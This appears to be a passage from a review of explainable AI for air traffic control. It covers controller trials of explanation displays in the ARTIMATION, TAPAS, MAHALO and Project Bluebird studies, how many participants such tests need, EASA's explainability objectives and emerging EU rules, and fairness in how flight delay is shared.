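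In *A multi-modal approach to measuring the effect of XAI*, Pushparaj, Reddy and colleagues (2023) tested software that predicts which exit a landing aircraft will take from the runway and shows the three inputs that contributed most to the prediction. Twelve participants used it in 67 trials involving unusual situations. The more transparent they found the software, the more they trusted it, even though its predictions were often wrong. Their cognitive load and complacency rose as well. Participants rated transparency themselves, so part of its link with trust may come from people who like a tool and rate everything about it highly. The rise in complacency is still a good reason not to count higher trust as a success.

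Working controllers trust a tool more in some situations than in others. In *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed two UK operations rooms and talked to 12 controllers. One said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool showed for a climbing aircraft "were never conflicts", and that controllers had to get good at filtering them out. Another considered a tool right 90% of the time and knew when to be careful with it. The researchers use the term "trust contours" for the boundaries between situations where controllers trust a tool and situations where they are careful with it.

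Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, describe how controllers learn these boundaries. They remember cases where a tool went wrong, hear about others from colleagues, learn how the tool works and compare it with their other tools. They are also trained never to rely on tools alone.

A single trust rating hides differences between situations. A controller might rightly rate a conflict detector 5 out of 5 for level aircraft and 1 for climbing ones, but the average of 3 would look mediocre. Researchers should ask about trust in each situation and compare the answers with how often the tool is right in that situation. They should also repeat the test after some weeks of use, because a two-hour session is too short for anyone to learn where a tool fails.

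### ARTIMATION: three displays for conflict resolution

Europe's ATM research programme funded three projects that tested explanations with controllers: ARTIMATION, TAPAS and MAHALO. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues report ARTIMATION's test of advice on resolving conflicts. The 21 participants were 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students about to start their first posts.

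The advice came from a genetic algorithm. It starts with many sets of possible flight paths and repeatedly keeps mostly the best, combining and altering them to produce new ones. It scores each set by how long any conflicts last, how long the paths are and how many turns the controller has to order. The participants saw its advice in three displays:

- Black Box showed the recommended paths, the turns in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
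- Heat Map added green areas where the algorithm had found safe paths and red areas where it had found conflicts.
- Storyboard showed the solution as a timeline, with a less efficient alternative and what to do if the controller acted late.

Each display had three exercises, the first for practice. In each exercise, participants watched a 45-second video of the traffic, then studied the display for 30 to 60 seconds. They drew the solution they would use and answered questions.

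Black Box, the plainest display, did best. On a five-point scale, experts rated their understanding of how the algorithm had produced its advice at 4.0 for Black Box, 3.5 for Heat Map and 3.2 for Storyboard, but these differences were not statistically significant. Across all participants, Black Box scored significantly higher than Storyboard for understanding, and higher than both other displays for acceptability. Trust didn't differ significantly between the displays. All 11 experts preferred Black Box, mainly because it let them decide faster. Of the ten students, six chose Black Box for future use, three chose Heat Map and one chose Storyboard.

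Participants felt they understood the advice best without an explanation. This may be because Black Box gave them the paths, the instructions and the smallest gap, which is enough for a controller to check a solution, and because it looked like the tools they already knew. The rating measures only how well participants thought they understood the advice. In a stricter test, they would predict what the algorithm would do if, for instance, one aircraft were 10 miles further back.

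Some experts disagreed with the advice because they would have shared the turns among several flights to avoid penalising one too heavily. The algorithm tended to move fewer aircraft, which is consistent with a scoring rule that counts turns. None of the three displays explained that rule. The experts might have learned more from a short briefing on it than they did from the heat map.

Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving out explanations when controllers have to decide quickly, and using them in training, development and later review. The advice is sensible, but the test didn't measure how much attention reading an explanation takes away from live traffic, since participants had no other aircraft to manage while they studied the display. The published results also cover how people rated and reacted to the displays, so they don't show which display led to the safest solutions.

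### What the brain recordings add

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, come to a more favourable conclusion about Heat Map, apparently from the same 21 participants. They compared it only with Black Box and used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Their workload index was

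workload = theta activity at the front of the head / alpha activity further back

Theta and alpha are brain rhythms of different frequencies. Theta tends to rise with mental effort and alpha tends to fall, so both changes raise the index.

The index was lower with Heat Map (p = 0.034; if the displays had the same effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time). The reduction was similar for experts and students. Cartocci and colleagues conclude that the map made the advice easier to process, but the index could also have fallen because participants examined the advice less carefully. Measuring whether they noticed bad advice would help distinguish these possibilities.

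The statistical evidence is also weak. The analysis covers four outcomes, and the workload result isn't significant after a common correction for multiple tests, which lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. Heat Map made no significant difference to how much participants expected the tool to improve their work, or to an EEG measure of acceptance.

Expertise affected some answers more than the display did. Students were more willing than experts to use the software and expected it to help them more in their work, but the two groups' measured workload didn't differ significantly. The experts' average age was 41 and the students' was 22, so age may explain some of the difference in attitude.

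Cartocci and colleagues report that participants were more willing to use the software with Heat Map (p = 0.048), which contradicts the earlier paper by Hurter and colleagues. Both papers measured willingness by combining the same two questions, about wanting to use the tool in future and liking its interface, but Hurter and colleagues found that Black Box scored significantly higher. If both papers analysed the same answers, one of them must have reported the direction wrongly. Until the researchers explain the difference, this result shouldn't count as evidence for heat maps.

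### Testing SHAP and asking what controllers need

ARTIMATION also tested SHAP, in a second task about take-off delays. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) summarise the results in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* Controllers saw bar charts from SHAP, LIME and DALEX, another explanation tool. Red bars showed inputs that increased the predicted delay, green bars those that reduced it, and a blue bar the total. The controllers preferred DALEX but criticised all three for not making clear why the listed inputs mattered operationally. Changing the explanation method wouldn't fix that if controllers can't use the model's inputs.

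Fennedy and colleagues asked eight licensed controllers from four countries when they would want an explanation. The controllers imagined a busy sector where software had found a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude, and they considered 11 goals they might have in that situation. All eight would want an explanation to help them write a report, seven to justify the decision to a supervisor, and six to learn from the software or to find out why it treated two similar conflicts differently. They were less likely to want one when they already agreed with the advice.

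These answers are about an imagined system, and people may want something different in live traffic. Still, they suggest testing explanations on slower tasks as well as split-second decisions. For example, researchers could ask controllers to write incident reports with and without seeing SHAP values, and have an investigator who knows what happened check the reports for errors.

### TAPAS: flow management and conflict resolution

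Valle, Lema and colleagues describe in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* how the TAPAS project tested two prototypes with operational staff from ENAIRE, Spain's air traffic control organisation. Each test lasted three days. The researchers watched the participants at work, gave them questionnaires and debriefed them.

The flow management prototype planned delays for the following day. Each flight was a separate reinforcement learning agent that could add at most 10 minutes of delay at each step of the simulation. A decision tree imitated the agents' decisions and listed reasons for and against each choice.

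Flow managers found the explanations appropriate but wanted to see the effect on sectors instead of on individual flights, along with totals such as the delay saved. They did not need the step-by-step record of how the program reached its solution, though they thought it might help in training and certification. They were willing to let the program act by itself without many explanations as long as it worked, which is how they already rely on EUROCONTROL's slot allocation software.

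The conflict-resolution prototype showed the aircraft involved, the time until the conflict, the predicted separation and a ranking of possible clearances, but had no separate explainer. The researchers first put this information on a second screen, then moved it to the radar screen so that controllers didn't have to look away from the traffic. Controllers said they would prefer one recommended solution, with the others available on request. A three-dimensional map of the conflict gave them little information beyond what the radar already showed.

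The controllers often accepted solutions they wouldn't have chosen, as long as they resolved the conflict. Most said that more explanation wouldn't necessarily have improved their understanding, because they often had little time and could rely on their own experience. TAPAS didn't compare the prototypes with versions that gave less information, so it can't show whether the decision tree or the conflict table improved anyone's decisions. The paper also doesn't report the number of participants or any questionnaire scores.

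TAPAS tested what happened when the conflict-resolution program malfunctioned while it was in control. In every run, the controller noticed and resolved the remaining conflicts. Valle and colleagues had expected this from well-trained controllers. A malfunction may also be easier to notice than a plausible clearance with too little separation, so future tests should include both.

The controllers worried that they would lose the skill to take over if they spent years only monitoring. In the UK, controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified for a sector, according to Procter and Rouncefield. A test with currently practising controllers therefore can't show how well they would catch errors after a long period of only monitoring.

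### MAHALO: personal style and transparency

In the MAHALO project, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested whether controllers respond better to advice that matches their own style or to advice that comes with more information. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* reports their experiment with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. The data from two controllers were faulty, which left 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

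Each controller first solved 36 conflicts without advice. Four to six weeks later, they supervised a program that proposed new headings. The proposals came from one of three models: a personal one based on the controller's own solutions, a group one based on everyone's, and an optimised one that did not take their preferences into account. The study also used three displays. The first showed only a line for the new heading. The second added a solution space diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds. The third added a text explanation that included the program's target separation.

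Each controller saw every combination of model and display in two traffic scenarios, for a total of 18 runs. The researchers recorded whether the controllers accepted the advice, how long they took and how much they changed the planned separation. The controllers also rated their workload, how much they agreed with the advice, how well they understood it and how similar it was to their own solution.

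The source of the advice affected how much controllers agreed with it, but not consistently. They agreed more with the optimised advice than with the personal advice in one Italian scenario, but less in one Swedish scenario. One reason may be that the optimised advice aimed for a separation of 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden, where it also came later.

The personal advice also didn't always reflect how a controller works. The researchers had only six solutions to each conflict from each controller, and most controllers varied which aircraft they turned or in which direction. If a controller turns the first aircraft right in four attempts and the second left in two, no single piece of advice matches their style.

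The displays had no consistent effect on any of the seven measures. If anything, controllers responded slightly less well to advice that came with more information. Westin and colleagues suggest that the extra detail made it easier for controllers to see when the separation in the program's advice differed from the one they preferred.

Westin and colleagues split the controllers by how close their usual separation was to the optimised advice. In one Italian scenario with the fullest display, the closer half typically left the planned separation unchanged, while the other half typically changed it by 2.57 miles. Judged by acceptance, the explanation did badly with the second group, but it may have helped them notice that the advice didn't suit them. Westin and colleagues argue that explanations should aim for informed decisions rather than more agreement.

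This is a good argument, but the evidence for it is limited. Seven measures, two scenarios in each country and three displays allowed 84 comparisons between the two halves. About four would be statistically significant by chance, and the researchers found 11. Some of these are probably real, but it's hard to know which. The experiment also didn't include advice known to be unsafe, so a controller who changed a heading was expressing a preference rather than catching an error.

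### Project Bluebird: watching agents and grading them

Project Bluebird is a partnership between the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, which provides air traffic control in the UK. It has tested two programs, Hawk and Falcon, in two ways. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts. Falcon plans the paths of many aircraft together and searches for an efficient combination.

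In a study with preliminary results, Procter and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud as they watched both programs handle simulated traffic. The display highlighted the relevant aircraft and listed recent clearances. For Falcon, it also showed each aircraft's planned path. Hawk doesn't plan beyond its next clearance, so the controllers had to work out what it would do next from what it had done so far.

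The display helped the controllers diagnose some errors, including Hawk's excessive caution about the aircraft that was catching up at only 12 knots. It didn't show them why Hawk kept giving headings to one aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation, but they still recognised this as "over controlling".

They found Falcon harder to follow, and one commented that its display was "a lot to interpret". Falcon is a more complicated program than Hawk, but it also had more on the screen. Showing Falcon's traffic both with and without the planned paths would reveal how much of the difficulty came from the display.

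The controllers' trust fell when a program repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues report that controllers could understand a program and consider it safe, yet not trust it because the way it controlled traffic fell below their professional standards. If those judgements were right, the display served its purpose even though trust fell.

Bluebird's other approach is to grade the programs like trainee controllers, which doesn't test whether anyone understands them. Carvell and colleagues adapted the five-month basic course that NATS gives its trainees, which follows requirements set by the UK regulator. An instructor watches each program handle three half-hour exercises that its developers haven't seen, and writes a report on each exercise. A certified assessor then decides whether the program is good enough in each of four areas: safety, controlling,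 planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors.

A program must reach the standard in all four to pass, and neither has. In January 2025, Falcon reached it only in coordination and Hawk in none. By August 2025, a revised Hawk reached it in everything except safety. Falcon failed on safety without any loss of separation, because it sometimes left aircraft where they might not have stayed apart if something had gone wrong. The assessor noted six such failures by Hawk and one unsafe clearance. A test that counted only losses of separation would have missed all of these.

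After the first round, the developers also used the reports to make Hawk identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and its planning grade improved. SHAP values might show which inputs affected a clearance, but not whether it fell short of what instructors teach.

To check whether instructors agree, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven of them score each of 19 recorded exercises, some performed by human trainees and some by programs. Agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 means everyone ranked the exercises identically. The scores were about as consistent for programs as for trainees.

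Grading helps decide whether a program is good enough to use, while an explanation helps a controller judge a single clearance from a program already in use. Passing three exercises doesn't rule out later mistakes. If the exercises were independent tests, a program that passed all three could still have a true failure rate as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level.

The two approaches would work well together, because the instructors' reports identify clearances that experts consider unsafe. Researchers could replay Hawk's exercises to other controllers, pausing before some of these clearances and some good ones. Half the controllers would see the relevant aircraft highlighted and half would not, and the researchers would count how many unsafe clearances each group rejected. Researchers could use the same test for the step-by-step replay that Kent and colleagues built for Mallard.

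### How many controllers a test needs

Of the displays tested, only the runway-exit aid's top three inputs and ARTIMATION's delay charts were similar to a SHAP chart. The others were heat maps, timelines, tables, a decision tree, solution space diagrams and planned paths, so those tests don't show whether SHAP helps controllers. The two closest tests give some reason to doubt that it does, since complacency increased in one and the inputs lacked operational relevance in the other.

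The samples are also small. When the same people rate two displays, the smallest average difference that a study has a good (80%) chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × s / √n

where n is the number of participants and s is the standard deviation of their individual differences between the displays. Suppose s is 1 point on a five-point scale. ARTIMATION's 21 participants could then detect a difference of about 0.6 points, and its 11 experts alone about 0.8. For MAHALO, the figures would be about 0.7 points for the Italian group and 0.75 for the Swedish one. A smaller benefit could easily have gone unnoticed, so a result of "no significant difference" doesn't mean that an explanation had no effect.

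Measuring errors takes even more data. If controllers accept 20% of bad advice without an explanation, researchers would need about 200 pieces of bad advice for each display to detect a fall to 10%, or 10 per display for each of 20 controllers. This treats every decision as independent, which is only roughly true when one person makes many of them. If one recommended clearance in five is bad, each controller has to judge 100 clearances across the two displays, more than five times the 18 runs per controller in MAHALO's experiment.

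Short recorded clips would make the test practical, because the controller only has to accept or reject one clearance in each. But clips leave out the work of managing other traffic, so researchers should repeat the test in a smaller live simulation, include some of the same errors, and record how long each decision takes.

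## What regulators ask of explanations

A developer who wants to put a model into service has to convince a regulator as well as controllers. The fullest European account of what that involves is still the concept paper EASA published in March 2024. It defines AI explainability as the "capability to provide the human with understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. An accurate SHAP chart does not meet this definition if it arrives too late or its reader can't use it.

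The concept paper is non-binding guidance, but EASA is now drafting formal specifications on the same subjects. The paper's 19 explainability objectives are a reasonable indication of what a developer will have to show.

### Which systems need new explanations

EASA grades AI systems by how much authority they have:

| Level | What the system does | EASA's example | New explanations for the user? |
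|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Improves the information a person works with | Conflict probe with AI-improved climb profiles | No |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | Improved sequence of arriving aircraft | Yes |
| 2A | Cooperates with the user under a fixed division of tasks | Conflict detection and resolution | Yes |
| 2B | Shares a goal with the user and can reassign tasks in real time | Virtual co-pilot | Yes |
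| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person able to override it | One person on the ground managing several drones | Yes |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody supervising | Fully autonomous control of a sector | No, because there is no user |

At Level 1, the user makes every decision and carries out every action, while at Level 2 the system can select and carry out actions itself and the user can override it. A program that recommends a turn but leaves the controller to issue the clearance therefore looks like Level 1B, even though EASA uses conflict resolution as its example of Level 2A. Its developer would have to provide explanations at either level.

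The conflict probe, a tool that checks a planned climb for conflicts, is a more doubtful case. EASA expects controllers to use it exactly as they use today's tools and so asks for nothing extra. But one controller told Procter and Rouncefield that controllers have had to get good at filtering out a tool's false conflicts for climbing aircraft. If a learned climb model removes most of those false conflicts, the same habit could lead a controller to dismiss a real one. Although the display would look the same, the controller would need a briefing on how the new tool's errors differ from the old one's.

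For Level 1A, EASA also relies on existing rules for designing displays, but ATM has few. Aircraft manufacturers have to follow detailed requirements meant to prevent crew errors in the cockpit. EASA acknowledges that the main EU regulation on air traffic management has no equivalent for controllers' equipment. An organisation that changes its system has to assess the effect on people's safety, but not necessarily how well the equipment suits its users. EASA instead refers developers to guidance from SESAR JU and EUROCONTROL.

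In ATM, software assurance levels reflect the harm a failure could cause, with level 1 the most critical. Engineers, certifiers and investigators need explanations at every level, but how much they need depends mainly on the level. In 2024, EASA said it would at first accept supervised learning models only at levels 3 and 4, and unsupervised ones only at level 4. Better explanations would not have made a model acceptable at level 1 or 2.

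### Stakeholders and methods (EXP-01 to EXP-03)

The developer has to list everyone who needs explanations other than the user, state what each needs, and document the methods that will meet those needs. SHAP can be one of those methods. EASA's examples, such as saliency maps and local approximations, mostly suit networks that recognise images, and the agency calls them illustrative.

EASA wants these explanations to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, reveal any remaining bias and help show that there is no unintended behaviour. SHAP helps with the first two but is weak evidence for the third, because a sample of explanations can miss rare behaviour. If a developer explains a model's outputs for 10,000 randomly chosen flights and finds nothing odd, the true rate of odd explanations could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. That would be 9 a day in a network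 with 30,000 daily flights. The sample also provides no evidence about conditions absent from it.

The developer also has to make clear whether an explanation describes the whole model or one output. For SHAP, the documentation should also give:

- the version of the model and the output being explained, including its units
- the reference flights used for the baseline
- the way the software fills in missing inputs
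- the algorithm, the software version and any random seed

Without these details, a second engineer can't reproduce the numbers. Some of the details will need revising if another control centre installs the model. EASA applies EXP-03 again after such a move, even if the people who need explanations stay the same. With a baseline taken from the old centre's traffic, the explanations would compare each flight with an average that the new centre's staff have never seen.

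### Confidence and monitoring (EXP-04 to EXP-08, EXP-18 and EXP-19)

EASA wants the system to give a confidence level for each output. The system also has to check that its inputs, outputs and confidence levels stay within specified limits, and record the results. SHAP can't perform any of these functions.

Suppose a delay model consists of decision trees, and no tree splits on the inbound aircraft's lateness above 180 minutes. An aircraft that is 400 minutes late then follows the same branches as one that is 181 minutes late. If the other inputs are the same, the predictions and the SHAP values are identical. A dispatcher could not tell from the chart that the model had never learned to distinguish the two cases, but a simple range check on the lateness would reveal the problem.

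The distribution of the inputs matters as well as their range. If 2% of the training flights had an inbound aircraft more than an hour late and 20% of this month's flights do, the traffic has changed even though every value may still be within the limits. SHAP could help a developer decide how urgent the change is, because a shift matters more in an input the model relies on heavily.

A predicted range of delays shows a model's confidence better than an attribution does, provided the developer has checked how often the actual delay falls inside the range. A predicted probability can also show it if events given a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time.

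Users also need procedures for handling a warning from these checks, and timely information when conditions make the system unsafe. For a conflict detection tool, the warning might be that an aircraft type was missing from the training data. The controller should then have instructions on whether to ignore the tool for that aircraft or switch it off.

### Recording (EXP-09)

EASA identifies three uses for recorded data. The organisation using the system monitors safety in daily operation, the developer looks for deviations such as drift in the inputs, and official investigators reconstruct accidents and serious incidents. Recording must start automatically, no later than the system itself. Records for investigators must survive long periods without power and come with the tools needed to read them.

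Saved SHAP values can't replace the recorded inputs and outputs. An analyst can compute SHAP values later from the inputs, but the organisation also has to keep the version of the model that was running and the reference flights for the baseline. The inputs take little space to store. If a conflict tool uses 20 numbers for each of 30 aircraft and updates every 5 seconds, its inputs add up to 432,000 numbers an hour, or less than 2 megabytes at 4 bytes each.

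If controllers see explanations at work, the system should record those too, so that an investigator knows what was on the screen.

### Clarity and relevance (EXP-10 to EXP-12)

The remaining objectives concern the user. For each output, the developer has to work out what explanation the user needs and present it clearly and unambiguously. A SHAP bar labelled "late aircraft: +11" is ambiguous, because the reader can't tell whether it means minutes or percentage points, or what the baseline is. "Late aircraft: 11 minutes, compared with last year's average flight" is better, but the reader may still assume that a punctual aircraft would save 11 minutes.

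EXP-12 is harder to meet. The user has to be able to use the explanation to judge whether the proposed decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests six kinds of content, illustrated here for a program that proposes turning aircraft 2 left in the earlier encounter:

| Content | Example for the left turn | Can SHAP provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep the aircraft at least 5 miles apart | No |
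| Training background | Trained only on aircraft in level flight | No |
| Reasoning | The steps taken, or the weight of each factor | Partly |
| Context | A third aircraft rules out a descent | Only if the model has that aircraft as an input |
| Trade-offs | A slightly longer route for a wider gap | No |
| Data sources | Position from radar, wind from a forecast | No |

Even for explaining reasoning, SHAP gives an input's effect relative to a baseline, which a controller could easily misread as the input's general importance. Mallard, the rule-based agent described earlier, does better on this list because it records its search for a clearance.

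A developer can test EXP-12 by planting bad advice, as in the controller tests described earlier. Trust ratings are unsuitable because an explanation that warns of a malfunction is useful but, as EASA points out, won't increase trust in the system.

### Detail and timing (EXP-13 to EXP-16)

SHAP values can be added together, so an explanation can easily show more or less detail. The Lisbon explanation could show 11 minutes for the aircraft, 5 for the slot and 1 for everything else, and users could click to see the full list. EASA describes three ways to set the level of detail in systems that let users adjust it: the designer can choose a default, users can choose for themselves, or the system can adapt to the situation. In the last two cases, the recording should include which version each user saw.

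EASA also suggests that people who trust a system may be satisfied with less detail than those who don't. But trust is a poor basis for deciding how much to show them, because a controller who trusts a faulty tool too much is the person most likely to need the extra information. It would be safer to set the level of detail by the task and the time available.

EASA wants users to be able to request an explanation, and developers to decide when each explanation appears. Information about a short-term action should generally come before the action. For example, a program that can send clearances itself would show the controller a proposed turn before sending it to the pilot. When time is critical, EASA sees no benefit in explaining a decision in real time, so the explanation can come afterwards.

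TreeSHAP is fast enough for explanations on request, but KernelSHAP may not be.

SHAP may be most useful in controller training. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for what users learn about a system before they work with it and later use to interpret its behaviour. An instructor could use SHAP values from thousands of past cases to find situations where a model relies heavily on one uncertain input, such as the climb rate. Controllers could then practise with those cases and see when the tool was wrong, without having to read a SHAP chart while handling live traffic.

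### Validity (EXP-17)

EASA lists five attributes of a good explanation for users: understandability, relevance, level of detail, timeliness and validity. It suggests how to demonstrate the first four but not validity, which the developer still has to ensure.

The objective doesn't define "valid" either. It could mean that an explanation reflects how the model works, including its mistakes, or that it correctly identifies the real causes of a delay. The first meaning makes more sense, because EASA has separate objectives for checking the model's performance. A developer should state which meaning applies before running tests.

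The faithfulness checks described earlier could serve as the evidence if the developer sets the pass mark in advance. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen explanations fails, the true failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Nobody knows yet whether EASA would accept that figure for a conflict detection tool.

A general technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), may help to fill the gap. It includes methods for evaluating explanations and covers their role in verifying a system. It isn't specific to aviation, so the developer would still have to choose air traffic test cases and justify the pass mark.

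### From guidance to rules

In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including transparency, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation law so that new aviation rules on AI safety components must take those requirements into account. A supplier of conflict-detection software can therefore expect to meet the Act's requirements mainly through aviation rules.

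The proposal still grades systems by authority and adds safety impact as a criterion, as EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a site about drone rules, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and places explanations for users in DS.AI.170, a specification on human-centred design. The exclusions listed in the article include systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. Because this account is second-hand, a developer should work from the draft itself.

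The same article says the draft covers only supervised and unsupervised learning. If so, it excludes the reinforcement-learning agents that researchers have built to resolve conflicts. The proposed third issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, does include those agents, along with Level 3 systems. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a blog post on the new issue's opening chapters, reports that it still separates explanations for users from those for engineers, certifiers and investigators.

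The third issue also adds a Level 0. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) defines it as automated gathering and analysis of information with no direct contact with users and no link to decisions. EUROCONTROL's climb-rate network could be hard to classify under this definition, because flow managers never deal with it directly but would use the traffic counts it affects to decide on restrictions.

The conference paper includes the principle that an AI tool used in safety work may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently checks its output, but does need it if people rely on the output without such a check. The same reasoning could sensibly apply to SHAP software. An engineer who uses SHAP to argue that a conflict model ignores an aircraft's airline could check this by changing the airline and rerunning the model. If the SHAP chart is the only evidence, a certifier has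 good reason to ask for evidence that the software is correct.

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on the NPA closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal is supposed to apply the general specifications to particular parts of aviation. EASA had planned it for 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Until it appears, ATM suppliers won't know exactly how the specifications will fit into the rules they already follow.

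The regulation that delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for safety components covered by sector-specific EU law. The 2028 date is more relevant to ATM, but what a supplier has to do by then depends on the aviation rules.

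The amendments also narrow the meaning of "safety component". A system that only assists users or improves performance won't automatically count as high-risk if its failure poses no risk to health or safety. A program that resolves conflicts between aircraft is almost certainly still a safety component, but a model that predicts flight delays for an airline probably isn't. Models that predict sector overload are harder to classify because a false warning causes delay, but a missed overload could leave a controller with more traffic than is safe.

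The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* notes another change, which extends the link with the AI Act to seven more articles of the aviation law. Aviation keeps its existing authorities and its own approval and enforcement procedures.

### The FAA and industry standards

The Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance contains principles and planned work, but no numbered list of explanation objectives like EASA's. One principle is to treat AI that finishes learning before it enters service differently from AI that keeps learning in use. This matters for explanations because tests of an explainer apply to the version of the model the developer used. If a delay model retrains every night, test results from one day may not hold the next.

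A joint working group of EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, and SAE, an engineering standards body based in the United States, is working on an industry standard. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list the group as WG-114/G-34. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives December 2026 as the target date for EUROCAE's version, ED-324.

That paper also explains why the existing software standard, DO-178C, doesn't suit neural networks. Engineers normally trace each requirement through the design to the source code. A neural network's behaviour comes from training and is stored in its weights, so no particular line of code corresponds to a requirement such as "detect a conflict at least five minutes ahead". SHAP can't restore this traceability. It can show that closing speed contributed to an alert, but the certifier needs tests across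 the whole range of conditions to show that the model will raise an alert in time whenever it should.

The paper also objects that a model may give different outputs for the same input. This applies to systems that sample their answers, as language models often do, but a gradient-boosted delay model returns the same number every time.

EASA's 2024 concept paper similarly describes explainability as impractical without confidence in the model's performance and intended behaviour, which has to come from checks on the data, the training and the finished model.

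### Explaining plans in the UK's digital twin

Project Bluebird has tried to apply EASA's objectives to agents that control simulated traffic. Its simulator, BluebirdDT, is a digital twin of the airspace handled by the London Area Control Centre and draws on records of more than 20 million flights, according to the case study *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin of en route UK airspace* (2026) sets out the claims that developers should be able to support with evidence before anyone relies on the simulator. One claim is that the agents can explain their plans with sufficient accuracy and fidelity.

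The framework ties this claim to three of EASA's objectives. The simulator's logs meet the recording objective. To meet the relevance objective, the display shows the agent's plans in a format that imitates the strips controllers use to follow each flight. This suits agents that plan ahead, such as Falcon, but not Hawk. For the validity objective, human assessors judge the agents' planning as they would a trainee's.

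These assessments are good evidence of whether a plan is sensible, but they can't fully establish whether the explanation is valid. An instructor might approve a plan that the agent then doesn't follow, or reject one that accurately describes the clearances it intends to give. Developers can check this directly in the simulator. Suppose an agent displays 200 planned clearances and gives 180 of them as shown. Developers could examine the other 20 and find that the traffic had changed in 15 cases, for instance because a pilot responded late, and that the agent departed from its plan for no visible reason in the remaining 5. In those 5 cases the display misled its reader, even if the plan was sensible.

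## Using explanations to check for unfair treatment

A model can be accurate, well explained and approved by a regulator, and still make some airlines wait longer than others. Whether that is unfair depends on what "fair" means, and in air traffic management the word has three common meanings:

- People don't suffer discrimination, for example because speech recognition software understands some accents better than others.
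- Airlines and airports get equal treatment when there isn't enough capacity for everyone.
- A model is equally accurate for different aircraft types and regions.

A system can be fair in one sense and unfair in another. A conflict detection tool that misses more conflicts involving turboprops than jets protects turboprops less well, though it may not discriminate against any group of people. A delay model could be equally accurate for every airline and still support a policy that always makes the same airline wait.

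### What EASA's fairness objective covers

EASA's 2024 concept paper includes fairness in an ethics assessment, where it covers only effects on individuals or groups of people. Developers check whether their system could have such effects and, if not, record that conclusion. The paper places bias in training data under learning assurance, which deals with errors in the data and the training.

Under objective ET-04, developers should avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias in data sets and trained models, so far as that bias could harm performance and safety. The objective applies, for example, if a model underestimates traffic from one region because its training data contain few flights from there, since this could lead to a sector overload. But if a program gives its longest delays to the same small airline every day while keeping every sector within capacity, nobody is less safe. ET-04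 would then apply only if "performance" includes how evenly the program shares delay.

EASA suggests that developers comply through policies, procedures, guidance or controls that make staff aware of unfair bias. A developer could do all of this without comparing delays across airlines.

Waller's slides set ET-04 beside the data governance article of the EU's AI Act. The article is broader, since it also covers bias that harms fundamental rights or leads to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. A program that allots delay could easily influence its own future inputs. If it gives flights from one airport long delays and its developer retrains it on those delays, the new version will learn that flights from that airport usually wait.

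### How Europe and the United States share delay

Europe has traditionally given flights slots in the order they would have reached the restricted airspace, a rule called "first planned, first served" that EUROCONTROL (2023) sets out in an earlier edition of the flow management manual. The default rule in the United States, rationing by schedule, works similarly but uses the published timetable. Airlines generally accept these kinds of rules as fair because they keep flights in their original order.

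The current manual adds priorities meant to reduce total delay. According to Pierre, when two flights compete for a slot, the one with the higher priority factor gets it. This makes delays harder to explain. Under the old rule, an airline could compare planned entry times to see why another flight was ahead. Now it may also need the priority factors, which the Network Manager's staff can see in their slot list.

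A small example shows what priority can and can't achieve. Three flights want to enter a sector a minute apart, but a restriction allows one every two minutes:

| Flight | Planned entry | Slot in planned order | Slot if flight 3 has priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | 10:00 (no delay) | 10:00 (no delay) |
| 2 | 10:01 | 10:02 (1 minute) | 10:04 (3 minutes) |
| 3 | 10:02 | 10:04 (2 minutes) | 10:02 (no delay) |

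The total delay is 3 minutes either way, so within this restriction, priority only changes which flights wait. Priority can reduce the total when flights cross several restrictions, because each flight's delay is the longest one imposed by any of its restrictions. If flight 2 has to wait 3 minutes for a restriction elsewhere, it can't use the 10:02 slot, so the slot can go to flight 3.

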